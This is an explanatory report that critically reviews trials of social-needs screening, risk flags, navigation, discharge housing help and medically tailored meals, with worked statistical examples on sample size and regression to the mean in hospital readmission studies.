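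One alert reminded staff to screen any adult without an up-to-date social-risk screen. Another prompted them to add the needs they found to the patient's list of diagnoses. The remaining tools were mainly for patients with uncontrolled blood pressure or diabetes. For example, if a doctor ordered insulin for a patient who was short of food, the software suggested discussing how to match the dose to what the patient could eat. Other prompts concerned cheaper drugs or a choice between 30 and 90 days' supply, and a checklist let staff record how they had adapted the care plan.

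Staff used some of these tools far more than others. In *Adoption and impact of clinical decision support tools*, Gold, McGrath and colleagues (2025) report that response rates varied between clinics from 9% to 45% for the screening reminder, from 16% to 74% for the documentation alert, and from zero to 23% for the record of care-plan changes. Staff almost always noted whether patients were taking their medicines, as they were already supposed to, but almost never recorded why a patient was not.

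Screening and documentation rose compared with the control clinics. Blood pressure control improved in both groups, but significantly more in the clinics with the tools. Blood sugar control, measured by the HbA1c test, did not differ between the groups.

The care suggestions seem unlikely to have produced the improvement in blood pressure. If the clinic with the highest use had 100 patients with uncontrolled blood pressure, staff recorded a change of plan for 23 of them, and one change in five worked, about five patients would have their blood pressure brought under control, compared with none at a clinic where nobody used the checklist.

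Staff may have adapted care without recording it. Some told OCHIN that they already tailored treatment to patients' circumstances and saw little need for a tool to help them do it. Pisciotta, Morrissey and colleagues (2025), in *Help us document what we already do*, reported a similar complaint from the pilot. Staff in three clinics wanted help documenting their actions more than they wanted recommendations, and the team redesigned the tools accordingly. More screening could therefore have helped by giving nurses new information about patients, which they acted on but didn't record. This explanation is plausible, but OCHIN acknowledges that the study did not establish a direct link between changes in care and the better results.

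The way clinics joined may also explain the result. According to *COHERE*, the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry record, the researchers randomly divided eligible clinics into controls and possible recipients, then approached the possible recipients in random order until six agreed. The controls did not have to agree to anything. A clinic that volunteers for new software may have more staff to spare, or a manager already working on blood pressure, and with only six such clinics, one or two energetic ones could move the average. Comparing everyone in the two original groups would have avoided this problem but diluted any effect. Three of the six clinics also received some help putting the tools into use.

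The trial is therefore good evidence that reminders get clinic staff to ask about needs and record them. The blood pressure result is encouraging, but the social information may not have caused it.

These findings apply only partly to hospitals. A clinic sees the same patient several times a year and can change a prescription if the first one fails, whereas a ward team has a few days before it hands the patient to people who may not read its notes. Blood pressure also responds directly to drugs the clinic prescribes, while a readmission can follow from a fall, an infection or a family caregiver having to go back to work. Every clinic in the trial had done more than 200 social-risk screenings in the previous year, so staff were used to the questions.

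Clinic staff ignored the suggestions partly because they already knew their patients. A flag could be more useful to a hospital physician who met the patient only the day before, although the Utah physicians seemed to prefer getting this information from a case manager.

### A risk score with navigation in Baltimore

*Piloting a Clinical Decision Support Tool to Identify Patients With Social Needs* (Hatef, 2024) describes the plan for a Johns Hopkins trial in five primary care clinics that combined a flag with personal help. Software calculated a social risk score from data such as illnesses, earlier needs and past hospital visits. Social workers and care managers reviewed the score and the reasons behind it for each patient in the intervention group, then decided who needed a full assessment. Those patients could then get navigation and a referral to one of five community organizations,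 through a system meant to report back on what happened. Control patients received usual care.

The trial planned to enroll 590 patients. In about six months, the researchers contacted 1,648 eligible patients, all African American adults from poor neighborhoods, and 92 (5.6%) enrolled. The registry record, *Social Risk Score, Clinical Decision Support Tool and Closed Loop Referral*, lists a final enrollment of 251 and a completion date of May 2025, but final results do not seem to have appeared.

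In *An electronic health record-based platform for social needs assessment and navigation services*, Hatef, Richards and colleagues report preliminary results for only the first 92 patients. Staff judged that 19 of the 44 intervention patients needed further assessment and 25 did not. The researchers compared these two subgroups with the 48 controls, counting patients whose social needs had decreased after three months. The third row below combines the two subgroups.

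| Group | Patients | Fewer needs recorded by other clinicians | Fewer needs recorded by the study team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention, further assessment | 19 | 8 (42%) | 3 (16%) |
| Intervention, no further assessment | 25 | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| All intervention patients | 44 | 10 (23%) | 4 (9%) |
| Control | 48 | 11 (23%) | 1 (2%) |

Hatef and colleagues emphasize the 42%, and the difference among the three groups in other clinicians' records is statistically significant (p = 0.021). But the three groups were not formed at random. Staff picked the 19 because they seemed to have serious needs, and only people with needs can have fewer of them later. The fair comparison is between everyone assigned to the platform and everyone assigned to usual care, and those two groups did equally well in the other clinicians' records. In the study team's own records, the platform did better by four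 patients to one, a gap that chance would produce about one time in five.

The score also led staff to pass over some patients. At least two of the 25 they passed over must have had a recorded need, since it later went away. Staff may have known about those needs and judged them minor. But in a larger program, someone should check what happens to patients with low scores, because nobody will call them.

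The abstract reports neither completed referrals nor hospital visits. Hospital and emergency visits were among the planned outcomes, but 251 patients would be too few to detect all but a very large change in them. Because the platform combined a score with navigation, even a clear benefit would not have shown that the score was needed, since social workers might have done as well with a list of patients in random order.

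### How many patients a hospital trial would need

Suppose a hospital hopes that a flag will cut readmissions from 15% to 14%, roughly what Penn's flag might have achieved with good help behind it. For an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.15 × 0.85 + 0.14 × 0.86] / (0.15 − 0.14)²

or about 19,500, which makes 39,000 in all. The Utah team enrolled 4,130 patients in 28 months and would have needed more than 20 years. A trial that took its outcomes from hospital records and skipped the telephone survey could go much faster, but it would still need several large hospitals.

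A smaller trial could follow only flagged patients. Suppose one inpatient in five has a flag, 20% of those patients normally return, and showing the flag to staff lowers this to 15%. The overall rate would fall by the same one percentage point, but the trial would need only about 900 flagged patients in each group, drawn from about 9,000 inpatients in total. The software would have to hide half of the flags, which is defensible for an unproven score but much harder to justify when a patient has just told a nurse that there is no food at home.

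Both calculations assume that researchers can randomize individual patients and keep the groups apart, which they probably can't do on a ward. A physician who sees a transportation flag for the woman in bed 4 may start asking the man in bed 5 how he is getting home. If control patients got half of the benefit this way, the difference between the groups would shrink to half a point, and the trial would need about 77,000 patients in each group. Because of this problem, called contamination, *A Multifaceted Implementation Strategy to Increase Out-of-Office Blood Pressure Monitoring* randomized whole medical practices.

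Sharing a social worker between flagged and control patients causes the opposite error, making the flag look better than it is. If flagged patients take up hours that would otherwise have gone to the controls, the controls do worse than usual. When a whole unit uses the flag instead, the result includes any harm to the unit's other patients.

Patients on the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, so each patient adds less information when a trial randomizes units. The required number of patients grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per unit and ρ is the share of the variation in readmission that lies between units. With 1,000 patients per unit and a ρ of 0.001, the factor is about 2, so each group would need 39,000 patients on 39 units, half of what a trial that randomized individuals would need with contamination. With a ρ of 0.005, the factor is about 6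 and each group would need about 117,000 patients, so randomizing individuals would be better despite the contamination. A hospital system can estimate ρ from its past discharges before it decides. It should also check how often staff move between units, since a physician who rotates from a flagged unit to a control unit keeps the habit of asking.

Hospitals that already plan to introduce a flag could switch it on in a few units at a time, in random order, as the San Francisco team is doing with its heart failure tool in outpatient clinics. Each unit then serves partly as its own control, which reduces the number of units needed. Hospitals can't do this once every unit has the tool. At Duke, where DIHI already provides its AI summaries for every inpatient, researchers have to rely mainly on earlier patients for comparison, as in Utah.

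## Two trials of personal help after a flag: Camden and Accountable Health Communities

In most of the trials so far, staff learned about a patient's social risks and then decided for themselves what to do. Two larger randomized trials tested personal help that lasted weeks or months. One enrolled 800 inpatients in Camden, New Jersey. The other was the randomized part of the federal Accountable Health Communities experiment, and its main analyses covered about 66,000 people.

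### Intensive help for Camden's most frequent patients

The Camden Coalition, a local health care organization, designed its program for "superutilizers", people who use health care far more than most. Staff searched a shared database of hospital records for adults with at least two hospital stays in six months, several chronic illnesses, and signs of social difficulty, such as homelessness, drug use or a lack of family support. *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020) reports that the program attracted national attention and that other cities copied it before a randomized trial had produced results.

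In that trial, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 800 patients to the program or to usual care. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) reports that staff visited eligible patients at the bedside in two Camden hospitals between June 2014 and September 2017 and invited them to join. The patients were 57 on average, and one in 20 had a job. Two-thirds had a mental health diagnosis, a third had a diagnosis related to drug use, and a tenth were homeless.

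After discharge, a team of nurses, social workers, health coaches and community health workers helped patients in the program group for an average of 120 days, coordinating medical appointments and trying to connect them with social services. *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*, a review of such programs, reports that 95% of the program group engaged with the team. But less than 30% of patients had both a home visit and a visit to a doctor's office after discharge. Some patients had no stable home or phone, many had mental health or drug problems, and doctors had few appointments available. The program did not increase the use of government benefits.

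Readmissions hardly differed between the program and control groups. Yang and colleagues analyzed the 782 patients with complete discharge records, 393 in the program group and 389 in the control group. Within 180 days, 60.1% of the program group and 61.7% of the control group had returned to the hospital. After adjustment, the odds of readmission were 5% lower in the program group, with a plausible range from 29% lower to 28% higher. Patients averaged 1.45 readmissions with the program and 1.48 without it.

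Better Care Playbook's summary of the trial suggests that a shortage of housing and addiction treatment may have limited what the team could do. That fits the finding on benefits, since a social worker can help a patient apply for housing but can't increase the supply. The shortage doesn't explain why the medical side of the program also failed to reduce readmissions, though the missed early visits may help explain it.

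### Why both groups improved

Patients in the trial averaged 2.7 admissions in the six months before they joined. Over the next 180 days, the program group averaged 1.45 and the control group 1.48. As one of the researchers told MIT News, "you see the exact same pattern" in the control group. Without that group, the Coalition could have presented the program group's fall of almost half as a great success. If the 2.7 includes the stay during which staff enrolled the patients, part of the fall is automatic, because patients had to be in the hospital to join.

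The MIT Sloan Health Systems Initiative attributes the fall in both groups to regression to the mean. To see how large this effect can be, suppose a city has 10,000 people with chronic illnesses. Nine thousand average half an admission every six months, and the other 1,000 average two. These averages never change, but each person's admissions vary by chance. If the variation follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for events that occur independently, a person with an average of λ has exactly *k* admissions with probability e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. A program enrolls everyone with at least two admissions in the past six months.

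| Usual average over six months | People | Enrolled | Their admissions in the six months before | Their expected admissions in the six months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 812 | 1,771 | 406 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 594 | 1,729 | 1,188 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,406 | 3,500 | 1,594 |

Admissions among enrolled patients fall by 54%, although nobody has helped them. More than half of these patients usually stay out of the hospital and happened to have a bad six months. Admissions among the 8,594 people who did not qualify rise from 3,000 to about 4,900, so the citywide total stays the same, but the program has no reason to count admissions in this group.

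If the program prevented one admission in ten, admissions among enrolled patients would fall by 59% instead of 54%. A manager who sees admissions fall by more than half therefore can't tell whether the program works. The same problem affects any hospital that flags patients after several recent admissions, enrolls them in a program and then counts how often they come back.

### Which Camden patients took up the help

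Yang and colleagues, from the Camden Coalition and Kaiser Permanente, looked for a benefit among patients who were likely to use the program. They counted a patient in the program group as engaged if the patient met at least two of three conditions: receiving at least three hours of help in the first two weeks, having weekly contact for at least four of the first six weeks, and staying for 60 days or finishing sooner. They then used a machine-learning model to estimate each patient's likelihood of engaging from information collected before random assignment. Because they had estimates for both groups, they could compare likely participants who got the program with likely participants who did not.

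Among the 156 patients most likely to engage, 19.0% of the program group returned to the hospital within 30 days, compared with 31.2% of the control group. The program group's adjusted odds of returning were 48% lower (plausible range 3% to 72% lower). By 180 days the rates were 53.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results are weak evidence that some patients benefited. The researchers tested several outcomes in several subgroups, which makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. They also trained the model only on the program group, so it may have ranked those patients more accurately than the controls. If it partly memorized which program patients had engaged, the ones it ranked highest would include some who were already doing well. To limit this problem, the researchers used cross-validation, which tests a model on patients left out of its training.

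If the most engaged fifth of patients did 13 percentage points better than their controls at 180 days and the whole group did only 1.6 points better, the other four-fifths must have done about one point worse than their controls. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the program helped most of the people it was meant to serve.

The patients most likely to engage were older and had more lung and kidney disease. Nearly all had stable housing, and none had been arrested in the previous six months. Any benefit among them would be evidence that the program helps sick people with relatively settled lives. A flag for homelessness or drug use would identify many patients this team had trouble reaching.

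### A million people screened

The federal experiment was much larger and offered less intensive help. In it, 28 organizations, including hospitals, health systems and nonprofits, worked with local clinics and other sites (Beil, He and colleagues, 2026, *Accountable Health Communities (AHC) Model Evaluation Final Report*). Staff screened 1,113,432 people on Medicaid or Medicare for the five needs in CMS's tool and found at least one need in 37%. About 18% of those screened qualified for navigation because they also reported two or more emergency visits in the past year and did not live in an institution.

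In the randomized part, the Assistance Track, everyone who qualified got a list of local services, and some, chosen at random, were also offered a navigator. The navigator assessed the person's situation in depth, made a plan, referred the person to services and followed up until each need was resolved or nothing more could be done. This help could last up to a year.

The researchers used insurance records to follow people for up to four years. They analyzed 50,899 people on Medicaid and 15,181 on traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. People with both, about two-thirds of the Medicare group, are counted under Medicare. The table gives the results with 90% intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

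| Outcome | Insurance | List only | List and offer of navigation | Difference (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per person per month | Medicaid | $1,539 | $1,494 | −$45 (−$77 to −$13) |
| | Medicare | $3,033 | $2,921 | −$111 (−$205 to −$17) |
| Admissions per 1,000 people per quarter | Medicaid | 77 | 74 | −3 (−5 to −0.5) |
| | Medicare | 228 | 224 | −4 (−11 to 2) |
| Unplanned 30-day readmissions per 1,000 discharges | Medicaid | 241 | 223 | −18 (−32 to −4) |
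| | Medicare | 281 | 262 | −19 (−35 to −3) |
| Emergency visits per 1,000 people per quarter | Medicaid | 576 | 574 | −1 (−5 to 3) |
| | Medicare | 545 | 524 | −21 (−35 to −6) |

Unplanned readmissions fell by about 7% for both Medicaid and Medicare patients. Spending fell by 3% for Medicaid patients and 4% for Medicare patients. Admissions fell slightly for Medicaid patients. Emergency visits fell by 4% for Medicare patients but did not change for Medicaid patients.

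Beil and colleagues count a result as statistically significant if its p value is below 0.10, a looser standard than the usual 0.05. The Medicaid results for spending, admissions and readmissions also meet the usual standard. The Medicare results for spending and readmissions are borderline, with p values of about 0.05. The main analysis tested eight outcomes for each group, including visits to doctors, and 11 of the 16 results were significant at the looser standard. If navigation had no effect, chance would typically produce one or two. The 11 results aren't independent, since an avoided admission also lowers spending, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

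The report also includes a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior assumption about how large an effect is likely to be. It calls the evidence of lower Medicaid spending "decisive", but this means only that the probability of any reduction, however small, is above roughly 99%, which is about what the ordinary p value of 0.02 already implied. For Medicare spending, the prior assumption was that changes much larger than $100 a month were unlikely. This pulled the estimate from about −$111 to −$41, with a range from −$102 to +$20, so the Medicare saving is much less certain than the headline figure suggests.

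These effects are worthwhile but small for each person. The analysis covered 23,774 discharges among Medicaid patients offered navigation, so a reduction of 18 readmissions per 1,000 discharges means about 430 fewer readmissions, or one for every 84 people offered help. For Medicare, the figure is about one for every 32 people, because those patients were in the hospital more often. If a fifth of a hospital's discharges qualified for such help and their readmission rate fell as much as it did for Medicaid patients, the hospital's overall rate would fall by less than 0.4 of a percentage point, which a hospital that checked only its monthly rate would probably never notice.

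### The claim of $220 million in savings

Beil and colleagues estimate that lower spending saved $326 million, or $220 million after subtracting what CMS spent on the model. The 90% interval for the net savings is $15 million to $424 million, so the model probably saved money, but the amount is very uncertain.

Most of the estimated Medicaid saving probably comes from the Alignment Track, the half of the experiment that was not randomized. Everyone who qualified in this track was offered navigation, and organizations also worked to match local services to local needs. Its navigation group had nearly twice as many Medicaid patients as the randomized track's, and the estimated saving per Medicaid patient was twice as large, at $90 a month. The researchers had to compare Alignment Track patients with the randomized track's control group, whose members lived in other communities. They adjusted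 for measured differences and earlier trends, but a local change in Medicaid payments or hospital practice could still have affected the result.

The net figure also leaves out what food banks, charities and other public programs spent on the people referred to them. It shows whether CMS and Medicaid saved money overall, but not whether the help saved society more than it cost.

### Emergency visits before and after screening

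The control group in the federal trial followed the same pattern as Camden's. Its Medicaid patients made 2,443 emergency visits per 1,000 people in the second year before screening. The rate rose to 3,623 in the year just before screening, then fell to about 2,720 in the year after, even though these patients got only a list of services.

Visits among patients offered navigation fell from 3,580 to about 2,670, a drop of roughly 900. In the randomized comparison, only about 55 of those were attributable to navigation, so a before-and-after evaluation would have exaggerated the effect about 16-fold. Regression to the mean probably explains much of the drop. The pandemic also kept many people away from emergency departments, but it affected both groups.

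### Lower hospital use without more resolved needs

The model's designers expected navigators to get people food, housing or transportation, which would then improve their health. But the six-month survey found little difference between the groups in resolved needs.

A small difference in resolved needs that the survey missed is unlikely to explain all of the reduction in hospital use. Suppose resolving a need cuts a person's readmissions by a third, which would be a very strong effect. To reduce readmissions by 7% overall, navigation would have to resolve needs for an extra 21 of every 100 people offered it. A reasonably large survey would probably have detected a difference that large.

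Beil and colleagues suggest that navigators built trust, which made people more willing to use the health system well. The evidence comes mainly from interviews with navigators and others involved in the programs, who know what happened during the calls and visits but not how the same people would have fared without a navigator. Trust is a plausible explanation, especially for people who have had bad experiences with doctors, but the interviews can't show how much it mattered.

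The visit totals don't directly support the idea that the navigators' appointment reminders were the main reason for the improvement. If they were, people should have gone to more appointments. Medicare patients offered navigation made 4% fewer primary care visits and 3% fewer specialist visits than the control group, and primary care visits among Medicaid patients barely changed. A reminder might still have helped someone keep the one appointment that mattered, while better health made other visits unnecessary.

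The timing doesn't support reminders as the explanation either. Among Medicaid patients, the largest gap in readmissions came in the fourth year after screening, when the rate was 212 per 1,000 discharges with navigation and 266 without it. Navigators had stopped helping these people at least two years earlier. A lasting effect could come from trust or from learning how to get care. The gap could also be due to chance, because the fourth-year estimate is imprecise and includes only people who joined early enough to be followed that long.

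The evidence is somewhat better for partial help, such as a navigator arranging rides to the clinic but not to the supermarket. Those rides could prevent an emergency even though the person still had a transportation need. Emergency visits fell by 25 per 1,000 people per quarter among Medicare patients who lacked transportation, and by 3 among those who had it. Primary care visits held steady for patients without transportation and fell for the others. Traditional Medicare doesn't normally pay for routine rides to the doctor, while many state Medicaid programs do, so help with rides could matter more to Medicare patients. But spending on Medicare patients fell by about the same amount whether or not they had a transportation need, which suggests that rides weren't the main source of the savings.

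Almost half of the people surveyed reported a need at six months that they hadn't had at screening, which also makes the survey harder to interpret. For example, a navigator might help a family get food benefits in March, and the family might then fall behind on rent in June. Counting only the needs found at screening would miss the rent problem and any help the navigator gave with it.

### Who benefited most

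Beil and colleagues conclude that navigation helped most when people had complex needs, and suggest giving them priority where money is short. The evidence is mixed. Medicaid patients with several needs had larger reductions in admissions and emergency visits than those with one need, but smaller reductions in readmissions. Among people with one need, there were 222 readmissions per 1,000 discharges with navigation and 263 without it. Among those with several, there were 229 and 235.

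Another comparison is hard to believe as it stands. Among Medicare patients in programs that reward doctors for coordinating care, those offered navigation made 16% fewer emergency visits than their controls. Among patients outside those programs, those offered navigation made 10% more. The report presents both differences as highly significant and suggests that navigators and care coordinators reinforced each other's work. That could explain a larger benefit in the first group, but it doesn't explain why navigation would increase emergency visits in the second.

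The p values for these subgroups may be too small. People with Medicare but not Medicaid made up about a third of the Medicare sample. Their estimated saving was $104 a month with a p value of 0.07, which implies that the estimate is about as precise as the one for the whole sample. Normally, an estimate from a third of the people would be about 1.7 times as uncertain. Until another trial replicates these subgroup results, a hospital has little reason to use them to decide who gets a navigator.

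### What the federal trial left untested

Because both groups answered the questions and got the list, the trial can't show the effect of screening alone. The researchers note that the model's measured effect may also be smaller than it would have been in a comparison with people who got no help. Testing screening would require a third group who were never asked about their needs, but they would be hard to identify because staff learned who qualified by asking.

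CMS also did not let organizations spend the model's money on the services themselves, so they could pay a navigator to find an apartment but could not pay the rent. CMS acknowledges that some communities did not have enough services to meet demand and that navigators struggled to learn which organizations could take new people. The trial therefore tested help with finding existing services. Neither trial measured the effect of paying for more food or housing.

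The trial also did not focus on hospital discharge. Staff screened people before, during or after visits to many kinds of clinical sites. The final evaluation gives separate results by insurance, need and payment program, but not by where screening took place. A patient leaving a ward may need a ride and a meal the same evening, whereas a person who met a navigator after a routine clinic visit may have had time to solve a problem before it led to an admission.

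### Why the two trials may disagree

The trials' different sizes could explain these results more simply than the idea that light help works and intensive help does not. With about 390 patients in each group, the Camden trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 180-day readmissions from about 62% to 52%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller fall. It could easily have missed a benefit of the size found in the federal trial.

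Both studies measured readmissions within 30 days, so these can be compared more closely. In Camden, 26.7% of the program group and 30.1% of the control group were readmitted in that time. That relative reduction of 11% is larger than the 7% in the federal trial, but chance could explain it in a trial that small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7% reduction from the Camden control group's rate, a trial would need about 7,300 patients in each group, nearly 19 times as many as Camden had. The federal trial's Medicaid analysis alone included about 34,000 discharges.

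The patients were also very different. Those in Camden averaged 2.7 admissions in six months, whereas the federal trial's control group averaged about 0.5 in a year for Medicaid patients and 1.1 for Medicare patients. A few timely phone calls may help someone with a steadier life avoid an emergency, but a person with advanced lung disease, a drug problem and no home may need more than a team can provide in four months. The Camden reanalysis fits this idea, because the apparent benefit was concentrated among patients who had a lot of chronic disease but fewer social difficulties.

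The type of help could also matter. Camden's nurses and social workers had clinical skills that many of the federal navigators lacked, but they worked with patients for an average of four months, while the navigators could stay involved for a year. If patients' needs keep returning, longer support might be more useful than clinical skill. This is a guess, because no trial has randomly assigned similar patients to the two approaches.

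Two differences between the trials should have made it easier for Camden to show an effect. Camden's controls received usual care, while the federal trial's controls also got a list of services. The Camden patients had also agreed to take part before random assignment, while the federal analysis included people who turned navigation down. These differences therefore probably don't explain why the trials' results differed. Most likely, personal help can modestly reduce hospital use among people with social needs and frequent emergency visits, and the Camden trial was too small to show whether its patients benefited as much.

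## Housing and food flags: what hospitals can offer at discharge

Navigators in the federal trial could help people look for housing or food, but they could not pay for either. Some hospitals and health systems have given patients a bed or regular meals after discharge. The value of a housing or food flag depends largely on whether that help works and how much is available.

### The Veterans Affairs housing reminder

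The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for military veterans, introduced a housing screen in 2012. Its electronic record prompts staff to ask the questions on a VA form. The first is whether the veteran has had stable housing for the past two months, meaning a home they own, rent or stay in "as part of a household". A "no" counts as homelessness. If the answer is "yes", staff ask whether the veteran is worried about losing that housing in the next two months, and a second "yes" counts as a risk of homelessness. Veterans who screen positive can ask for a referral.

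Outpatient clinics normally ask these questions once a year, according to *Unstable Housing and Mortality Among US Veterans Receiving Dialysis*. After a positive answer they ask every six months, and after three negative screens in a row they ask every two years. This schedule is poorly suited to planning a discharge, because a veteran who loses an apartment in March may enter the hospital in June with a negative screen from January still in the record.

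Few veterans screen positive. *Homelessness response*, a guide for hospitals, gives a rate of 2.1% in the first months after launch, and the rate was about 1.3% in the first half of 2024. The reminder probably misses many homeless veterans. *Screening for Unstable Housing in a Healthcare Setting* (Ng, Gunatillaka and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which the reminder identified 32% of them and correctly ruled out 86.5% of the others. If it performed that way in ordinary clinics, more than 13% of veterans there would screen positive. The test must therefore have involved an unusual group, so the reminder's sensitivity may also be different in everyday use.

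The wording could explain some of the misses. Clinicians told researchers that the wording was vague or too formal, and that they used the reminder as a cue to ask about housing in their own way. A veteran sleeping on a brother's sofa could also truthfully report staying in a household, but the CMS tool would count that veteran as having a housing need.

The VA Office of Inspector General (2025) audited what happened after a positive screen. From January to June 2024, staff screened more than 2.4 million veterans and found 31,149 who were homeless or at risk. Of these, 18,250 (59%) asked for a referral. Staff are supposed to follow up within 30 days, but at 42 of 140 facilities, 25% to 71% of the veterans who asked for a referral got no follow-up in that time.

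A facility could follow up promptly and meet the VA's standard without any of its veterans finding housing. Staff can meet the standard by assessing a veteran's needs and making a referral, or by simply providing information about homelessness programs.

A different screen in north Texas was more closely linked to housing because staff from a homelessness program used it. Ng and colleagues report that 76% of the veterans who completed it had housing within three months of the study period. That rate is impressive, but the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many would have found housing anyway. The rate would probably be lower among patients on an ordinary ward, most of whom have no contact with such a program.

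### California's discharge law

In 2013, a psychiatric hospital in Nevada discharged a patient and sent him on a three-day bus trip to Sacramento. *How a Bill Becomes a Law* (Moulin and Lopez-Gusman, 2019) describes how this case and later news stories about homeless people led to California's Senate Bill 1152, which took effect in 2019.

The law lists what hospitals must offer homeless patients before discharge and requires staff to document it. *Implementation and Impacts of California Senate Bill 1152 on Homeless Discharge Protocols* (Aridomi, Cartier and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the original requirements. Hospitals had to offer a meal, clothing suited to the weather, medicines, vaccinations, infectious disease screening and referrals. Staff also had to check insurance, contact the patient's primary care clinician or the local intake system for homelessness services, and arrange transport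 to a destination within 30 miles or 30 minutes. From July 2019, each hospital also needed a written plan for working with outside agencies and a log of where homeless patients went. The law was temporarily suspended in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

The list did not include a place to live. Staff could complete every item for a patient who then slept outside.

At Stanford University's emergency department, visits by patients known to be homeless rose from 630 in the year to June 2019 to 1,530 the following year. Eakin, Singleterry and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of California's New Patient Homelessness Screening and Discharge Care Law*, attribute most of the rise to better identification, since the number of homeless people in the surrounding counties had been stable. They report that staff completed the checklist for 92% of the identified patients discharged from the department.

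Both results are partly circular. In the second year, the researchers identified some homeless patients by looking for a discharge checklist in the record. Anyone they found only this way added to the count and had a checklist by definition. The same method may explain why the share of these visits that ended in admission halved, from 18% to 9%, even though the number of admissions rose from 111 to 140. A search for discharge checklists would mostly find people whom doctors had sent home.

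Hospitals can also fail to recognize homeless patients whom other agencies already know. *Homeless Services Data vs Health Records to Recognize Homelessness* compared one institution's records with those of homelessness services and found that staff had potentially missed homelessness in 39% of admissions. The odds of missing it were almost three times as high in emergency visits. Linking the two sets of records might identify these patients without another questionnaire, although it would raise privacy questions.

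Aridomi and colleagues analyzed 32 interviews with staff and managers at 16 California hospitals. Many interviewees thought the law had made discharges more consistent. Some hospitals bought clothing in bulk, and two arranged for patients to leave with medicines from the hospital pharmacy instead of sending them to a free clinic. Staff also complained about the extra work and the lack of services outside the hospital. Neither California study measured whether more patients found shelter or whether the law kept them from returning to the hospital.

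### Homelessness, substance use and readmission

Mass General Brigham's *Substance Use Disorder and Homelessness “Stack” to Drastically Increase Hospital Readmission Risk* summarizes a 2026 study of more than 160,000 admissions to Massachusetts General Hospital over four years. After adjustment for demographics and severity of illness, patients who were homeless and had a substance use disorder had a 73% greater risk of readmission within 30 days than patients with neither problem.

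The researchers conclude that hospitals should address addiction, housing or both during the stay. That may be good advice, but the study only identifies patients who might benefit from help. It didn't test whether any available help would reduce their risk of returning. Suppose 12% of patients with neither problem return within 30 days. A 73% greater risk would mean that about 21 of every 100 homeless patients with a substance use disorder return. If software flags all 100 and staff give each of them the number of a full shelter, about 21 will probably still return.

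Part of the risk may also come from problems that housing alone would not solve. *Hospital readmission among people experiencing homelessness in England* compared 2,772 homeless patients with housed patients of the same age and sex from deprived areas. Within a year, 61% of the homeless patients had an emergency readmission, compared with 33% of the housed patients. But only 17% of the homeless patients had a planned readmission, compared with 30% of the housed patients. Some of the emergencies may therefore have followed treatment that homeless patients needed but never got. If so, help with keeping appointments could matter as well as a place to stay.

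### A bed after the hospital

Medical respite programs provide short-term beds for homeless patients who are too ill to recover on the street but not ill enough to stay in a hospital. The best controlled evidence comes from *Post-hospital medical respite care for homeless people in Denmark* (Bring, Kruse and colleagues, 2020), a study of 96 patients leaving hospitals in and around Copenhagen. Fifty-three were offered two weeks in a Red Cross center, with three meals a day and a nurse who helped with wounds, medicines and housing. The other 43 got help from hospital nurses at discharge but then had to find shelters and other services themselves.

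The main outcome was the cost of care over the first three months. It averaged €4,761 less per person in the respite group, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.10). The gap grew to €8,515 at six months and €12,603 at 12 months, and both differences were statistically significant. But the researchers decided on the 12-month analysis only after the trial had begun, and its result was no longer significant after they adjusted for education, other illnesses and type of homelessness. Quality of life hardly differed between the groups.

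Much of the early saving came from emergency admissions, which cost an average of €3,048 per person in the respite group and €7,139 in the control group over three months. This suggests fewer or shorter readmissions, but the published analysis compares costs rather than the number of patients who returned. The control group had spent more time in psychiatric wards before the trial, and the first six patients in the respite group were not randomly assigned. The result is promising, but a larger trial could easily find a much smaller saving.

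Bring and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Kertesz and colleagues in which discharge to a respite program halved the odds of readmission over three months. That program had highly specialized teams on duty around the clock and did not save money compared with discharge to streets and shelters. If a respite bed also halved the odds of readmission within 30 days, and each of the 100 patients in the example above got one, about 12 would return instead of 21. With only ten beds, the hospital would prevent about one readmission, however accurate its flag was.

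### Meals after discharge

Food is easier to supply than housing, and researchers have tested it in larger trials. *Effect of Medically Tailored Meals on Clinical Outcomes* (Go, Ambrosy and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that enrolled patients with heart failure, diabetes or kidney disease as they left five Kaiser Permanente hospitals. *Can “Food-as-Medicine” Help Patients With Heart Failure?* (AJMC, 2026) describes FOOD-HF, a trial in Dallas that enrolled patients within two weeks of discharge. *An Indigenous Food Is Medicine Intervention* (Eberly, George and colleagues, 2026) reports on MUTTON-HF, a trial in Navajo Nation for people with heart failure who had been in a hospital or emergency department in the past year.

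All three trials offered medically tailored meals, which dietitians design for people with a particular illness. Some patients in Dallas received boxes of fresh produce instead.

| Trial | People | Food | Hospital use within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | 1,977 | Meals for 10 weeks | No fewer admissions (2% higher risk, plausible range 14% lower to 21% higher) |
| FOOD-HF | 150 | Meals or produce for 90 days | 23 heart failure readmissions or emergency visits among 100 people with food, 9 among 50 without |
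| MUTTON-HF | 206 | 14 meals a week for 60 days | 40.6% of people with meals had an admission or emergency visit, 57.0% without |

Meals are unlikely to reduce admissions by much, since the Kaiser trial was large enough that it would probably have detected a big reduction. Patients who got meals did have a 35% lower risk of death and about half the risk of an admission for heart failure, but these results were exploratory, and some of the differences may be due to chance because the trial compared several outcomes. A later Kaiser study without random assignment, *Association of a Medicare Advantage Posthospitalization Home Meal Delivery Benefit*, also linked meals to better outcomes, mostly because fewer patients died. That makes a survival benefit more plausible, though healthier patients may have been more likely to use the meals.

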